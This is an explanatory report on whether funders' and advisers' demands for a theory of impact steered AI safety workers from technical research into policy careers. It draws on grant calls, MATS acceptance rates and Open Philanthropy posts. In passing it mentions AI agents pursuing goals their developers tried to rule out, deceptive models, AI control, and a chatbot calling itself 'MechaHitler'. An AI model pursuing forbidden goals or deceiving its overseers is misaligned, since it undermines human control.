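# Did funders' and advisers' demands for impact push AI safety talent toward policy careers?

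## The claim and the organisations it concerns

AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Technical AI safety is research and engineering that tries to make AI systems behave safely or to find out whether they do. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Policy careers are jobs in AI governance.

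In 2022 the field was still mainly technical. One rough count found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) that year, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. The technical side doubled in three years, while the non-technical side grew fivefold, from a quarter of the field to nearly half. The non-technical figures include advocates and forecasters as well as people working on governance.

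One explanation for the shift toward policy careers is that funders and advisers kept asking people exactly how their work would reduce the risk from AI. Philanthropic grants pay for many of the jobs in AI safety, and a few advice and training organisations help newcomers choose among them. On this account, people who wanted to draft safety rules for AI companies could answer the question fairly easily, while those who wanted to prove theorems about AI systems that hadn't been built yet found it harder, so the money, and eventually the people, went to policy.

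### Three claims in one

Funders and advisers wanted a theory of impact, which is a stated chain of steps from a piece of work, or a career, to a reduction in risk from AI. Funders usually call this a "theory of change". A governance researcher might reason that legislators could adopt a well-drafted testing rule, that companies would then have to test their models before release, and that some dangerous model would not be released as a result. An engineer might reason that a method for reading a model's internal workings would expose deceptive models if companies used it.

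An impact demand is a formal or informal request for such a theory before a funder gives money or an adviser gives a recommendation. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, made a formal one in its July 2024 *Request for proposals* for AI governance projects. Applicants had to show "a plausible strategy for reducing the likelihood and/or severity" of a global catastrophe from AI, and to show that this strategy justified the activities they wanted funded.

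The impact-demand explanation, then, is that these demands favoured governance because its theories of impact were easier to state and to fund. It bundles three claims, and each can fail on its own:

1. Funders and advisers made impact demands, and the answers affected who got money or a recommendation.
2. People who proposed governance work could meet those demands more easily than people who proposed technical work.
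3. What funders and advisers favoured changed which careers people took up.

A funder's written demand for a theory of impact is some evidence for Claim 1, but it isn't enough, because the answer may carry little weight in the funder's decision. Open Philanthropy's criteria also included the applicant's track record and strategic judgment. The managers of ARM Fund, a smaller fund for AI safety, write in *Our grantmaking process* that they are most excited by a clear theory but will still pay for good projects whose case is vaguer.

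Claim 2 is less obvious than it may look. The steps of a policy plan are often easy to picture, but someone can picture every step and still not know whether success would make outcomes better or worse, a problem called sign uncertainty. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay on Open Philanthropy's strategy, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which their colleague Luke Muehlhauser asked whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks, or increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Technical researchers face this problem too, because a safety method may also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. It isn't clear in advance whether the problem is worse in policy or in technical work.

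Claim 3 fails if people would have gone into policy anyway. Governments began to hire for AI work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a civil servant who joined one of the new AI safety institutes may never have faced a demand for impact from a funder or adviser. But the effects of government hiring and of these demands are hard to separate. Many of the institutes' recruits came from the nonprofit sector and had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships or research programmes, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A government job offer in 2023 could therefore depend on a grant made some years earlier.

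### The two fields and where they meet

In 2022, the research group AI Impacts described technical safety research as being about building AI that won't automatically cause catastrophe, and governance as being about "maneuvering the policy landscape to lower risk". The *AI governance* entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), defines governance as a field of study. That definition is too narrow for a question about careers, because many people in policy jobs do little research and mostly work on getting rules written or enforced.

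Technical AI safety jobs include research engineering and theoretical research. A research engineer on an AI company's safety team programs for much of the day, and might write and run a test for unsafe behaviour in an existing model. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, Google DeepMind's safety team once told applicants that a rough standard for this job was being able to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A theoretical researcher, for instance at the Alignment Research Center, works on mathematical questions about how future systems could behave, and much of that work is proving theorems.

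In governance, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, might write a report on export controls for AI hardware and later explain it to Congress. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes testimony of this kind by CSET researchers. A staff member of the Senate Commerce Committee is closer to the decision and may help write the legislation.

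Few people could do all four jobs. Technical safety work requires a quantitative background and usually programming. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, political and relationship-building skills matter as much as subject knowledge in policy work, and most federal posts require US citizenship. These requirements limit how many people could have switched between the two fields, whatever funders told them.

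Some work belongs to both fields. Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, especially for dangerous abilities. Engineers have to build them, and a law that requires models to pass them before release is only as good as the tests. Rules on computing power also have to be drafted by people who understand hardware. The first US restrictions on AI chip exports, in October 2022, used a performance threshold. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold.

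The overlap makes this report's question harder to answer, because funders and advisers classify the shared work differently. Open Philanthropy included both model evaluations and compute governance in its governance call, under "technical AI governance". 80,000 Hours gives METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as an example in its guides to both technical research and technical governance. A researcher who gives up interpretability, the study of why AI systems do what they do, for a job at METR could reasonably be counted as having moved to governance or as having stayed in technical safety. Any estimate of how many people moved will therefore depend on how the person counting classifies such jobs.

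### Who gives the money and the advice

Open Philanthropy, which gave away money mainly from the foundation Good Ventures, began funding AI safety in 2015 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the early years, Berger and Oehlsen write, it supported academic research, helped set up institutions that could study policy responses, and paid for programmes to bring people into the field. It has funded both technical safety and governance throughout, with more than 570 grants in total according to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*. It is by far the largest funder, so its practices matter most to the explanation that demands for impact pushed people toward policy careers.

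Several smaller funds work alongside it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, was the second largest in 2023, when it spent about $30 million on AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its median grant in the area at $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, for work on pandemics as well as AI. It reported about 250 grants for 2022, totalling about $10 million, an average of about $40,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) supports only AI work.

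The size of a grant affects who has to make the case for impact to a funder. In its governance call, Open Philanthropy preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects should ideally go to other funders. Applicants for grants of that size are usually organisations, and the people they later hire may never see the application. Individuals who sought funding for graduate study or a career change applied to a separate Open Philanthropy programme or to the smaller funds, and had to make the case themselves.

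80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It grew out of effective altruism and has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, according to its article *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most mental work.) It publishes career guides and a podcast, advises people one to one, runs a job board, and does some headhunting for employers. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, so when the two agree about the value of policy work, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

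The claim also concerns organisations that run courses and fellowships. BlueDot Impact, in London, runs introductory courses and has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022. It now also offers a free exercise, *Personal Theory of Impact*, in which newcomers spend at least 20 hours over two weeks talking to people in the field and trying things out. They then write a page or two on what they would work on for six months, and why. The result doesn't affect anyone's funding, but the exercise is good practice for meeting a funder's or adviser's demand for impact.

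Newcomers interested in governance can apply for fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which prepares people for US policy work, or Talos, which does something similar for Europe. MATS is a research fellowship mainly for technical safety. Much of this training depends on the same funder, Open Philanthropy, whose *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited applications for training in both technical research and governance.

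Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. CSET started its AI policy research in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about the technology. Public interest in regulating AI grew after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Britain and the US founded AI safety institutes in 2023. 80,000 Hours changed the order of its recommended careers in 2024, and Open Philanthropy opened its governance call that July. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical research, on which it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. In April 80,000 Hours turned nearly all its new effort to AGI. Over the whole of 2025, Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving during the year, gave more than $400 million to AI safety.

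### What "pushed" would mean

Funders and advisers could have enlarged governance in two ways. Diversion moves people out of technical safety into governance, as when a machine-learning graduate who would have worked on interpretability goes to a think tank instead. Expansion brings in people who would not have done technical safety, such as a lawyer who would otherwise have stayed at a law firm. Only diversion leaves technical safety smaller than it would have been. Even diversion is not bad in itself, since the graduate may well do more good at the think tank.

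The growth of the two fields doesn't settle which of these happened. Here are three invented histories, all of which end with the 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers of 2025:

| Without impact demands, 2025 would have had | Effect of the demands |
|---|---|
| 800 technical, 300 non-technical | Diversion of 200 people |
| 600 technical, 300 non-technical | Expansion by 200 people |
| 600 technical, 500 non-technical | None |

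Technical safety doubles after 2022 in every row, so its growth doesn't rule out diversion. Real histories would probably combine the rows. Nobody can observe the left-hand column, which is why "pushed" requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have done.

Advice written for technical people is where one would look for diversion first. The *Technical governance* guide recommends the path to people with technical backgrounds "even if they hadn't been considering governance as an option". If a reader was about to join an interpretability team and changed course, that is diversion. A reader who was going to build advertising software is a case of expansion, and the sentence on the page is the same for both. (This particular guide mentions a vote in Congress in January 2026, so in its present form it is too late to have moved anybody between 2017 and 2025.)

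The same difficulty comes up for grants. If Open Philanthropy had turned down a governance fellowship, another funder might have paid for it, or its fellows might have entered policy some other way. 80,000 Hours puts a version of this question to would-be grantmakers, and reports one case where a grantmaker had a fairly good answer. Coefficient Giving gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker there, thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them, because both had other offers. The grantmaker therefore knew the alternative at the time. To say that a funder or adviser pushed someone into a policy career, one would similarly want to know which other options that person had and which they would have taken.

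## How a demand for impact could steer careers

Suppose governance applicants give better answers when a funder asks about impact. More of them get grants, so governance organisations can hire. Advisers who ask the same question recommend governance more often. Students choosing a direction notice that governance has more openings, and some of them apply. Later applicants learn which proposals won and write similar ones. After a few rounds, many more people would have policy careers, even if nobody at the funder had intended this.

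### From a question on a form to a job

At least three funders asked applicants how their work would have an impact. *Grant applications and grand narratives*, a July 2023 forum post by an applicant who writes as Elizabeth, quotes the funders' application forms. The Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed, another grant programme, asked "what is the path to impact?" The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for an organisation's plan for improving humanity's long-term prospects.

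The question's effect on applicants is harder to establish. Elizabeth sought funding for narrow projects, such as nutrition tests for vegans in the effective altruism movement, and felt an urge to make things up and then to abandon the application. While applying to review the literature on stimulants, she began to add a protocol for people to test medication on themselves. She didn't want to develop one and removed it before submitting. Someone who had made grants at Arnold Ventures, a large philanthropy, agreed in the comments that such questions reward people who are "good at bullshitting".

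A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed, saying that in their experience most applicants took the question to be about what they expected to happen if the project went ahead, and that nobody had complained about it before. That is some evidence that the forms don't distort much, though people who were put off applying are unlikely to have sent feedback. Elizabeth also said she had no idea how typical she was. None of her examples compares governance with technical safety, so even if she is right about the pressure, it could favour either field.

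Funding would still favour some kinds of work if funders didn't ask about impact. Another commenter, who had worked mostly on US government grants, said that these require no causal argument about impact. Applicants compete instead on how well they know the agency's culture and its likely reviewers, according to the commenter, and the money goes to whatever sounds good to people already doing similar work. If AI safety funders had never asked for theories of impact, they might have favoured established research communities, which in 2017 would probably have been technical ones.

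For a demand for impact to steer careers, applicants' answers also have to affect funding decisions. At ARM Fund, one grantmaker assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5, others may add their own scores, and the fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. A persuasive theory of impact could lift a borderline proposal above the threshold, but the score doesn't show how much the theory contributed. For training programmes in governance, Open Philanthropy expected successful applicants to have a solid track record, a compelling case that the programme would help reduce catastrophic risk, or both. An established fellowship could therefore rely partly on its record.

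Applicants can learn what persuades judges. Elizabeth once gave "T will improve EA epistemics" as her whole theory of change, and it succeeded. (T was the project, and "epistemics" means how well a community reasons.) She dared to write so little only because she knew roughly how the judges thought and expected them to ask if they wanted more. Outsiders with equally good projects wouldn't have known that.

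MATS, the research fellowship, provides a more systematic hint of this. It asked applicants for summer 2026 to rank AI risks and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors put 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth of applicants on their ranked lists, and 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth. MATS calls this a theory-of-change score, but it measures agreement about which risks matter, not an understanding of how work would reduce them. It also wasn't part of the composite score that decided which applicants for empirical research reached the mentors. People who know the field's usual answers probably also have better research records, which could account for much of the gap.

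### What "easy to state" can mean

A demand for impact would steer people toward governance only if governance work met that demand better than other safety work, but funders and advisers look for different things. A funder reading a first proposal looks for a causal chain from the work to lower risk, and at renewal would like an output that someone can check. A student talking to an adviser mostly needs a next career step. The same work can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

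The best case that governance work can lower risk comes from nuclear policy. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that produced a report on the security of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The task force briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill that same year to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Luke Muehlhauser opened Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) with this history, in which it is clear who acted at each step and when.

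But Muehlhauser told it with hindsight, and in the same post he raised the problem of sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether an effect will be good or bad, which he had met more often in governance than in technical grants. Three years earlier, Carrick Flynn, who recruited for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been blunter. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a post he no longer endorses, he described the work of getting AI policies adopted as "mostly stalled". In his view, nobody knew whether policies such as a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents were desirable, and an early mistake could be hard to reverse. By 2026 the path from policy work to results looked shorter. MATS's *Policy and Governance* advertises its track on the grounds that decisions in the next 6–12 months will shape what companies build and what governments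 require. That makes influence easier to picture, but an applicant would still have to explain which decisions would be good.

On the technical side, the best case is an experiment on a fault that models already have. A researcher finds inputs that make an AI agent pursue a goal its developers tried to rule out, then finds a method that prevents this, and a company adopts the method. Open Philanthropy made much of the case for impact itself in its 2025 call for technical research. It gave two motivations, keeping roughly human-level AI agents under control and finding safety methods that would still work on far more capable systems, and listed 21 research areas that might help. Applicants first submitted 300 words, and the funder said only that it "may" ask them to connect their proposal to those motivations. Applicants to the governance call a year earlier had to explain for themselves how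 their work would have an impact.

It is hard to see a general advantage for governance, though it may have one over the more speculative technical work. Open Philanthropy warned that it would set a high bar for conceptual research on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It also admitted that its list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew.

Flynn thought most people couldn't yet contribute directly to AI policy. He advised them to study politics, law or quantitative social science, do relevant internships, and look for influential positions, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act once the right policies became clear. A student could follow this advice without a theory of impact for any particular law.

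For someone who already programmed well, the next step into technical safety was at least as clear as the next step into governance. They could reproduce published machine-learning results, then apply for research jobs. A lawyer would have had to start again. Many more kinds of people could see a way into governance, which suggests that it drew in new people more than it diverted them from technical safety. But there was no clear way into the governance work Flynn thought most urgent, which was turning vague strategic questions into ones that other researchers could study. He had no idea what made people good at it, and could only suggest trying a question and seeing how it went.

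Both fields now have a visible series of programmes that people can move through as they gain experience. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post that sorts programmes by the experience they expect, lists several in each field at both the intermediate and the most competitive stage.

Empirical technical work is probably the most likely to produce an output that can be checked within the grant period. Other researchers can run an attack on a model to see whether it succeeds, or test a new method on a benchmark, and Open Philanthropy expected single technical projects to take between six months and two years. Theoretical research is the least likely, because although others can check a proof once it exists, few people in this period could have promised one by a given date.

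Governance is in between, because it is easy to check that a think tank published its report and briefed some officials, but much harder to find out whether the officials then did anything differently. Nunn recalled that he and his colleagues had built a consensus in the Senate within about a month of hearing the nuclear report, which is about as good as evidence of influence gets. Open Philanthropy's governance call favoured research with a specific audience and a clear list of questions, and the funder preferred first grants of one or two years, with renewal after more evidence of success. ARM Fund accepts that governments may completely ignore a niche policy proposal, but funds such work anyway because the occasional success could be very large.

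Work on evaluations can be justified by governance's theory of impact as well as its own. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* gave as its first reason for funding better evaluations that policy proposals depend on them.

### Do funders neglect what is hard to see?

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) is the closest published argument to the impact-demand explanation. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but may well release one with an illegible problem they haven't noticed. Solving legible problems could then do harm, because it brings the release closer while the illegible ones remain. Dai adds that problems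 illegible to leaders are also more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, "and hence neglected".

That last step is the one that matters for careers, and Dai asserts it in a single sentence without evidence from grants. It also contrasts legible problems with illegible ones, rather than governance with technical safety. Asked for examples of legible problems, Dai named ones that AI companies' engineers work on, such as stopping a model from helping someone build a bioweapon. Dai's follow-up list of harder-to-see problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes a strategic one, the difficulty of winning an AI race while under safety constraints. If funders do neglect illegible problems, they would probably do so within each field, neglecting obscure strategy research as well as obscure mathematics.

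Many of the replies were about whether leaders would hold back a system with a known problem. One commenter doubted it, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". This weakens Dai's case that legible work is harmful, but doesn't affect the claim about funders. The same commenter also suggested that legible problems may tend to be more important, and that people may have neglected many of the obscure ones for good reason. If so, a funder who favoured clear proposals would be choosing well. Funders' demand for impact could still have steered careers, but that would no longer be much of a criticism of them.

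Another commenter observed that legibility depends on the audience. Specialist grantmakers may understand a problem that a minister would not. In September 2023, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that its managers disagreed most about grants meant to help people reason better "instead of directly being helpful with solving technical problems". These grantmakers seem to have considered technical work the more direct route to impact.

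### Why the final shares cannot settle it

Suppose 100 people apply for governance grants and 100 for technical ones, and a funder judges them all on their theories of impact. It passes 40% of the governance applicants and 20% of the technical ones. Now suppose the funder passes 20% of each group, but 200 people apply for governance grants instead of 100, perhaps because governments have started hiring and more people want to prepare for those jobs.

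| | Governance applicants | Governance pass rate | Governance grants | Technical applicants | Technical pass rate | Technical grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact test favours governance | 100 | 40% | 40 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| More people want policy work | 200 | 20% | 40 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Governance gets two thirds of the grants in both cases, so a list of grants wouldn't show which one occurred, but application counts and acceptance rates would.

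Real applications would be harder to interpret. Governance applicants might pass more often because they were better qualified, whatever their theories of impact, so it would be better to compare proposals of similar quality. The records could also miss a real effect. Suppose 200 technical people had meant to apply and half of them gave up when they saw the question about impact, as Elizabeth nearly did. The records would match the second row exactly, even though the impact demand had caused the whole difference.

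MATS selects people for a research programme and is not a funder, but it has published relevant acceptance rates. For its winter 2024–25 programme, it accepted 6 of 15 mentor applicants in governance (40%) and 32 of 71 in its four technical tracks (45%). Accepting one more governance applicant would have made the governance rate higher than the technical rate. Rates varied far more among the technical tracks, from 29% in interpretability to 61% in oversight and control.

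The figures for would-be fellows are larger, but come from after the period in question. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), offers for summer 2026 went to:

- 3.8% of the 445 people who chose policy and strategy
- 5.4% of the 373 who chose technical governance
- 5.2% of the 687 who chose theory
- 6.4% of the 1,683 who chose empirical research

Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap and a rate may not reflect one field alone. Still, neither set of figures shows any sign that selectors favoured governance. The figures can't show how Open Philanthropy treated the two fields, and its decisions mattered much more.

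Acceptance rates could also differ because a funder was short of staff. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 discussion, a grantmaker who also worked at Open Philanthropy said that only one person there worked full-time on technical safety grants. Another participant guessed that three to six people worked on governance. Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety research at the time, and the grantmaker warned against concluding that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. Strong technical proposals could have gone unread even if their theories of impact were clear. However, the staffing may have reflected what Open Philanthropy thought of the two fields, which would make it less of a rival explanation. When asked what they would love to fund but rarely saw, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers named well-thought-out governance projects,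 which would be surprising if governance proposals were easier to write.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Impact demands | Government demand | Too few technical grantmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Governance's share starts to rise when funders and advisers press for theories of impact, possibly well before ChatGPT | Little change before late 2022, then a steep rise | The share rises while technical grantmakers are scarce, and the rise slows once funders hire more |
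| Reasons people give | They couldn't explain how technical work would help, or an adviser persuaded them that policy would help more | New jobs and a chance to influence laws | No reply, or no open call, for technical work |
| Acceptance rates | Higher in governance for proposals of similar quality | Similar in both fields, with more governance applications | Lower or slower in technical safety, however clear the theory |
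| Growth within each field | Easily explained work grows fastest in both; theory and long-range strategy lag | Government posts, and research that governments can use, grow fastest | Technical work lags wherever it depends on the understaffed funder |

People's stated reasons for changing careers are weak evidence, because those who have learned to describe their careers in terms of impact will probably keep doing so in surveys. An early rise in policy careers would count against government demand being the only cause, but it might reflect advice like Flynn's, which sent people toward government before anyone had a clear theory of what they should do there. The growth of evaluations doesn't help much to distinguish between these explanations, since both impact demands and government demand predict it. It would be stronger evidence if theory and long-range strategy had both lagged behind the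 rest of their fields, because a shortage of technical grantmakers can't explain slow growth in strategy research.

The explanations can also work together. A theory of impact that ends with a legislator adopting a rule is more convincing when legislators want rules. Government demand for rules grew after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a funder could have approved more governance proposals without changing its test. Acceptance rates from before the release would therefore be better evidence than later ones of whether the test itself favored policy work.

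## The reasons funders gave for governance grants

Open Philanthropy funded AI governance for years before ChatGPT, and its staff publicly explained why. They mostly described governance as the harder field to justify, whereas they should have described it as the easier one if demands for impact favoured governance in those years.

Karnofsky (2020), the funder's chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* "hints of impact" from criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where its giving was most mature and aimed at near-term results. He did not include AI. A funder guided only by visible results would have had little reason to fund either technical or governance work on AI safety.

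### Grants that might do harm

Later in 2020, Luke Muehlhauser explained the reasoning behind the governance grants in his post for Open Philanthropy. He was looking for "intermediate goals" that a funder could pursue now to make good outcomes from advanced AI more likely later, but he found it hard to name any that would clearly help. He was unsure about both tighter regulation and faster AI development. Faster development might bring economic growth and less zero-sum politics, or it might leave too little time to build and test safety measures.

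In a footnote, he calculated how much this kind of doubt reduces a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. A second $1 million grant has the same chance of producing 100 units, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Although it is twice as likely to help as to harm, its expected value is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, half that of the first grant, so each unit costs $50,000.

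Muehlhauser gave the figures for a 0% and a 20% chance of harm. The same arithmetic gives the others:

| Chance of +100 units | Chance of −100 units | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 30 | about $33,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | no benefit at any price |

Open Philanthropy wanted every dollar to buy a minimum amount of benefit, though it hadn't settled on the minimum for AI. If the minimum were one unit of benefit per $40,000, a governance grant with a 20% chance of harm would fall short. A technical grant with no chance of harm would meet the minimum, at about $33,000 per unit, and get the money even though its chance of success was only 30%, lower than the governance grant's.

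Technical grants also carry some risk of harm, but Muehlhauser had seen that problem less often with them. He worked at the largest funder, and his comparison makes governance grants look harder to justify than technical ones. This counts against the idea that demands for impact pushed talent toward policy in the years up to 2020. But it is one person's experience, and he worked on governance, so he may have known its problems better.

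Open Philanthropy was willing to fund organisations with no interest in transformative AI (AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did), as long as Open Philanthropy's own staff thought the work had a decent chance of improving outcomes. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen recalled giving early grantees a lot of flexibility and funding people who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies. So in this period the demand for impact seems to have fallen mainly on the grantmaker. A Washington think tank could take the money without writing down how its work would prevent an AI catastrophe, so its staff would have had little chance to learn that policy was easier to defend.

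### People before policies

Muehlhauser's answer to sign uncertainty was to pay mostly for things that would be useful whichever policies turned out to be good. His post describes four kinds of work:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals are worth pursuing, for example at GovAI
- research and advocacy for the few goals he and his colleagues had come to favour
- building the field, through scholarships, career advice and support for institutions
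- training and advice for governments and companies, for example from CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank

His example of a goal worth advocating was better methods for gaining high assurance (strong grounds for trust) in advanced AI systems. This is largely a technical problem, so some of the governance money went to persuading people that technical safety was hard and needed more work.

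The post also lists 37 grants going back to 2015, with a rough guess at what share of each supported governance. The guess is over 90% for 22 of them. Fourteen of those 22 date from 2020 and only one from 2019, but that one was the five-year grant that launched CSET, so the number of grants is a poor measure of spending. Still, Open Philanthropy was making many more governance grants two years before ChatGPT, when Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals to support. He attributed the large changes in annual spending to staff time and to which opportunities came up.

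In some ways, "build the field" is itself an easy impact story. The director of a policy fellowship doesn't have to say which laws the fellows should support, only that governments will make important decisions about AI and that capable people should be there when they do. The director can also count fellows and the jobs they get within the grant period. If no good policy has appeared after five years, the director can always say that the important decisions are still to come.

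But if nobody knows whether tighter regulation would do good or harm, then it is still unclear whether 50 more people who can bring it about would do good, unless those people are likely to judge the question well when it comes up. Open Philanthropy was looking for highly capable people who were keen for AI to bring lasting, broad benefit. That makes the case for funding them more plausible, but the case then depends heavily on how well they were selected.

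Funders could also justify technical safety grants as field-building. Open Philanthropy was also paying for a fellowship for doctoral students in AI, which Karnofsky reported had taken its second class in 2019. So field-building gave governance no advantage over technical safety in meeting a demand for impact.

Muehlhauser named support for advice on AI policy careers as one of the ways Open Philanthropy was building the field. His list of grants has three to 80,000 Hours, with under 35% of each counted as governance. So by 2020 Open Philanthropy was paying for some encouragement toward policy careers, which is part of the impact-demand explanation. But it backed people because it couldn't yet make a good enough case for most policies, which is almost the reverse of the reason in that explanation.

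### A list of policies, with the doubts attached

Researchers in the field still saw the same problem just before ChatGPT's release. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went out in October and November 2022 to 229 people its organisers thought knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 replied. They ran it because limited "strategic clarity" seemed to be a key bottleneck, and they cited Muehlhauser on the point.

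Muehlhauser had earlier found it difficult to name goals, but "much has changed since then", he wrote the following April in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). The ideas included licences for developing the most capable models, compulsory safety tests with an independent auditor, incident reporting, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He wrote the list because many people had asked him for policy ideas after recent AI advances, and he was giving his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's.

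A governance job must have been easier to explain in 2023 than in 2020, because the applicant could point to a rule that someone needed to draft. People wanted policies, and a grantmaker who had been reluctant to name any wrote some down. The timing fits government demand at least as well as pressure from funders.

He still warned that many of the ideas could turn out to do more harm than good, that none was detailed enough to implement, and that the post shouldn't convince anyone. He left out subsidies for US chip manufacturing and AI research, which he had weakly favoured a year earlier. He now weakly expected them to be harmful because they might bring advanced AI sooner, though he thought more analysis could change his mind back.

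Two of the 12 ideas on the list are for governments to fund technical research, on AI safety and on information security, and several others would need engineers to make them work, so the list doesn't set governance against technical work either. Muehlhauser added that loosely targeted safety funding could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what safety methods can handle, so the sign uncertainty applies to technical research too.

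In December 2023, Open Philanthropy's *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) described 12 kinds of applicant who might use the funder's money to move into governance. Three had a background in computing: a hardware engineer, an information security specialist, and a machine learning researcher who wanted to move to the technical side of governance. The other nine included a lawyer, an economist, a national security expert and a would-be journalist. Few of those nine would otherwise have gone into technical safety, so if the post worked, it probably brought more new people into the field than it drew away from technical work.

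Even the machine learning researcher is not a clear case of diversion. Hazell gave evaluations and "AI control" (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned) as examples of what such a person might work on. Fourteen months later, tests of control methods were among the topics Open Philanthropy favoured most in its call for technical safety research. Someone who took the advice might have ended up doing work that the same funder counted as technical.

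Hazell wanted these people because governance was short of them, according to conversations with governance experts. This is different from claiming that governance is easier to justify. The shortage also doesn't show where people were most needed, since technical safety experts would presumably have reported shortages too.

Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 is better evidence for the impact-demand explanation. Open Philanthropy said its AI grantees had contributed to developments including a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Britain's AI Safety Summit, the US executive order on AI, and a meeting of American and Chinese scientists. None of these examples was a technical result. Apparently, it was by then easier to point to a success in governance than in technical safety. But annual reviews tend to feature events that readers have heard of. The same passage also lists a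 malaria vaccine, a Supreme Court ruling and new housing laws, and the funder described its role in all these developments as "sometimes modest".

### What funders asked applicants to explain

By 2024, applicants to Open Philanthropy's governance call had to deal with part of the problem Muehlhauser had struggled with in 2020. They had to make the case for impact themselves, starting with the short first-stage form. At the full review, the funder also considered whether they had identified important ways their project could go wrong or do harm.

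Open Philanthropy made a large part of that case itself in the technical call of February 2025. It addressed the objection that the most fundamental research can take decades to become useful, answering that dangerous AI might take many years to arrive, that society might decide to slow AI down, or that AI assistants might speed up the research. Theorists who applied could therefore take much of their theory of impact from the call. The theoretical study of how models generalise was also not among the few areas with a higher bar.

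Judging by the written reasons, then, the funder asked more of governance applicants than of technical ones when it came to showing impact. That needn't have put governance applicants at a disadvantage, because those who could explain their impact well would benefit from being asked. But the pattern is odd if the funder's questions were what held technical researchers back.

A list of approved topics can also disadvantage people with obscure projects, whether in technical safety or governance. In 2026, EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, announced that it was replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a new fund for both fields. It argued that funders who start from their own view of what should exist do well with ideas already "on someone's radar", and that open applications turn up projects nobody thought to ask for.

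Smaller funds mostly asked the same thing of every applicant. In an old application form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund required every charity, whether a policy institute or a mathematics group, to give a "plan for impact" in one to three sentences. It told applicants that a very short explanation was fine if it made sense.

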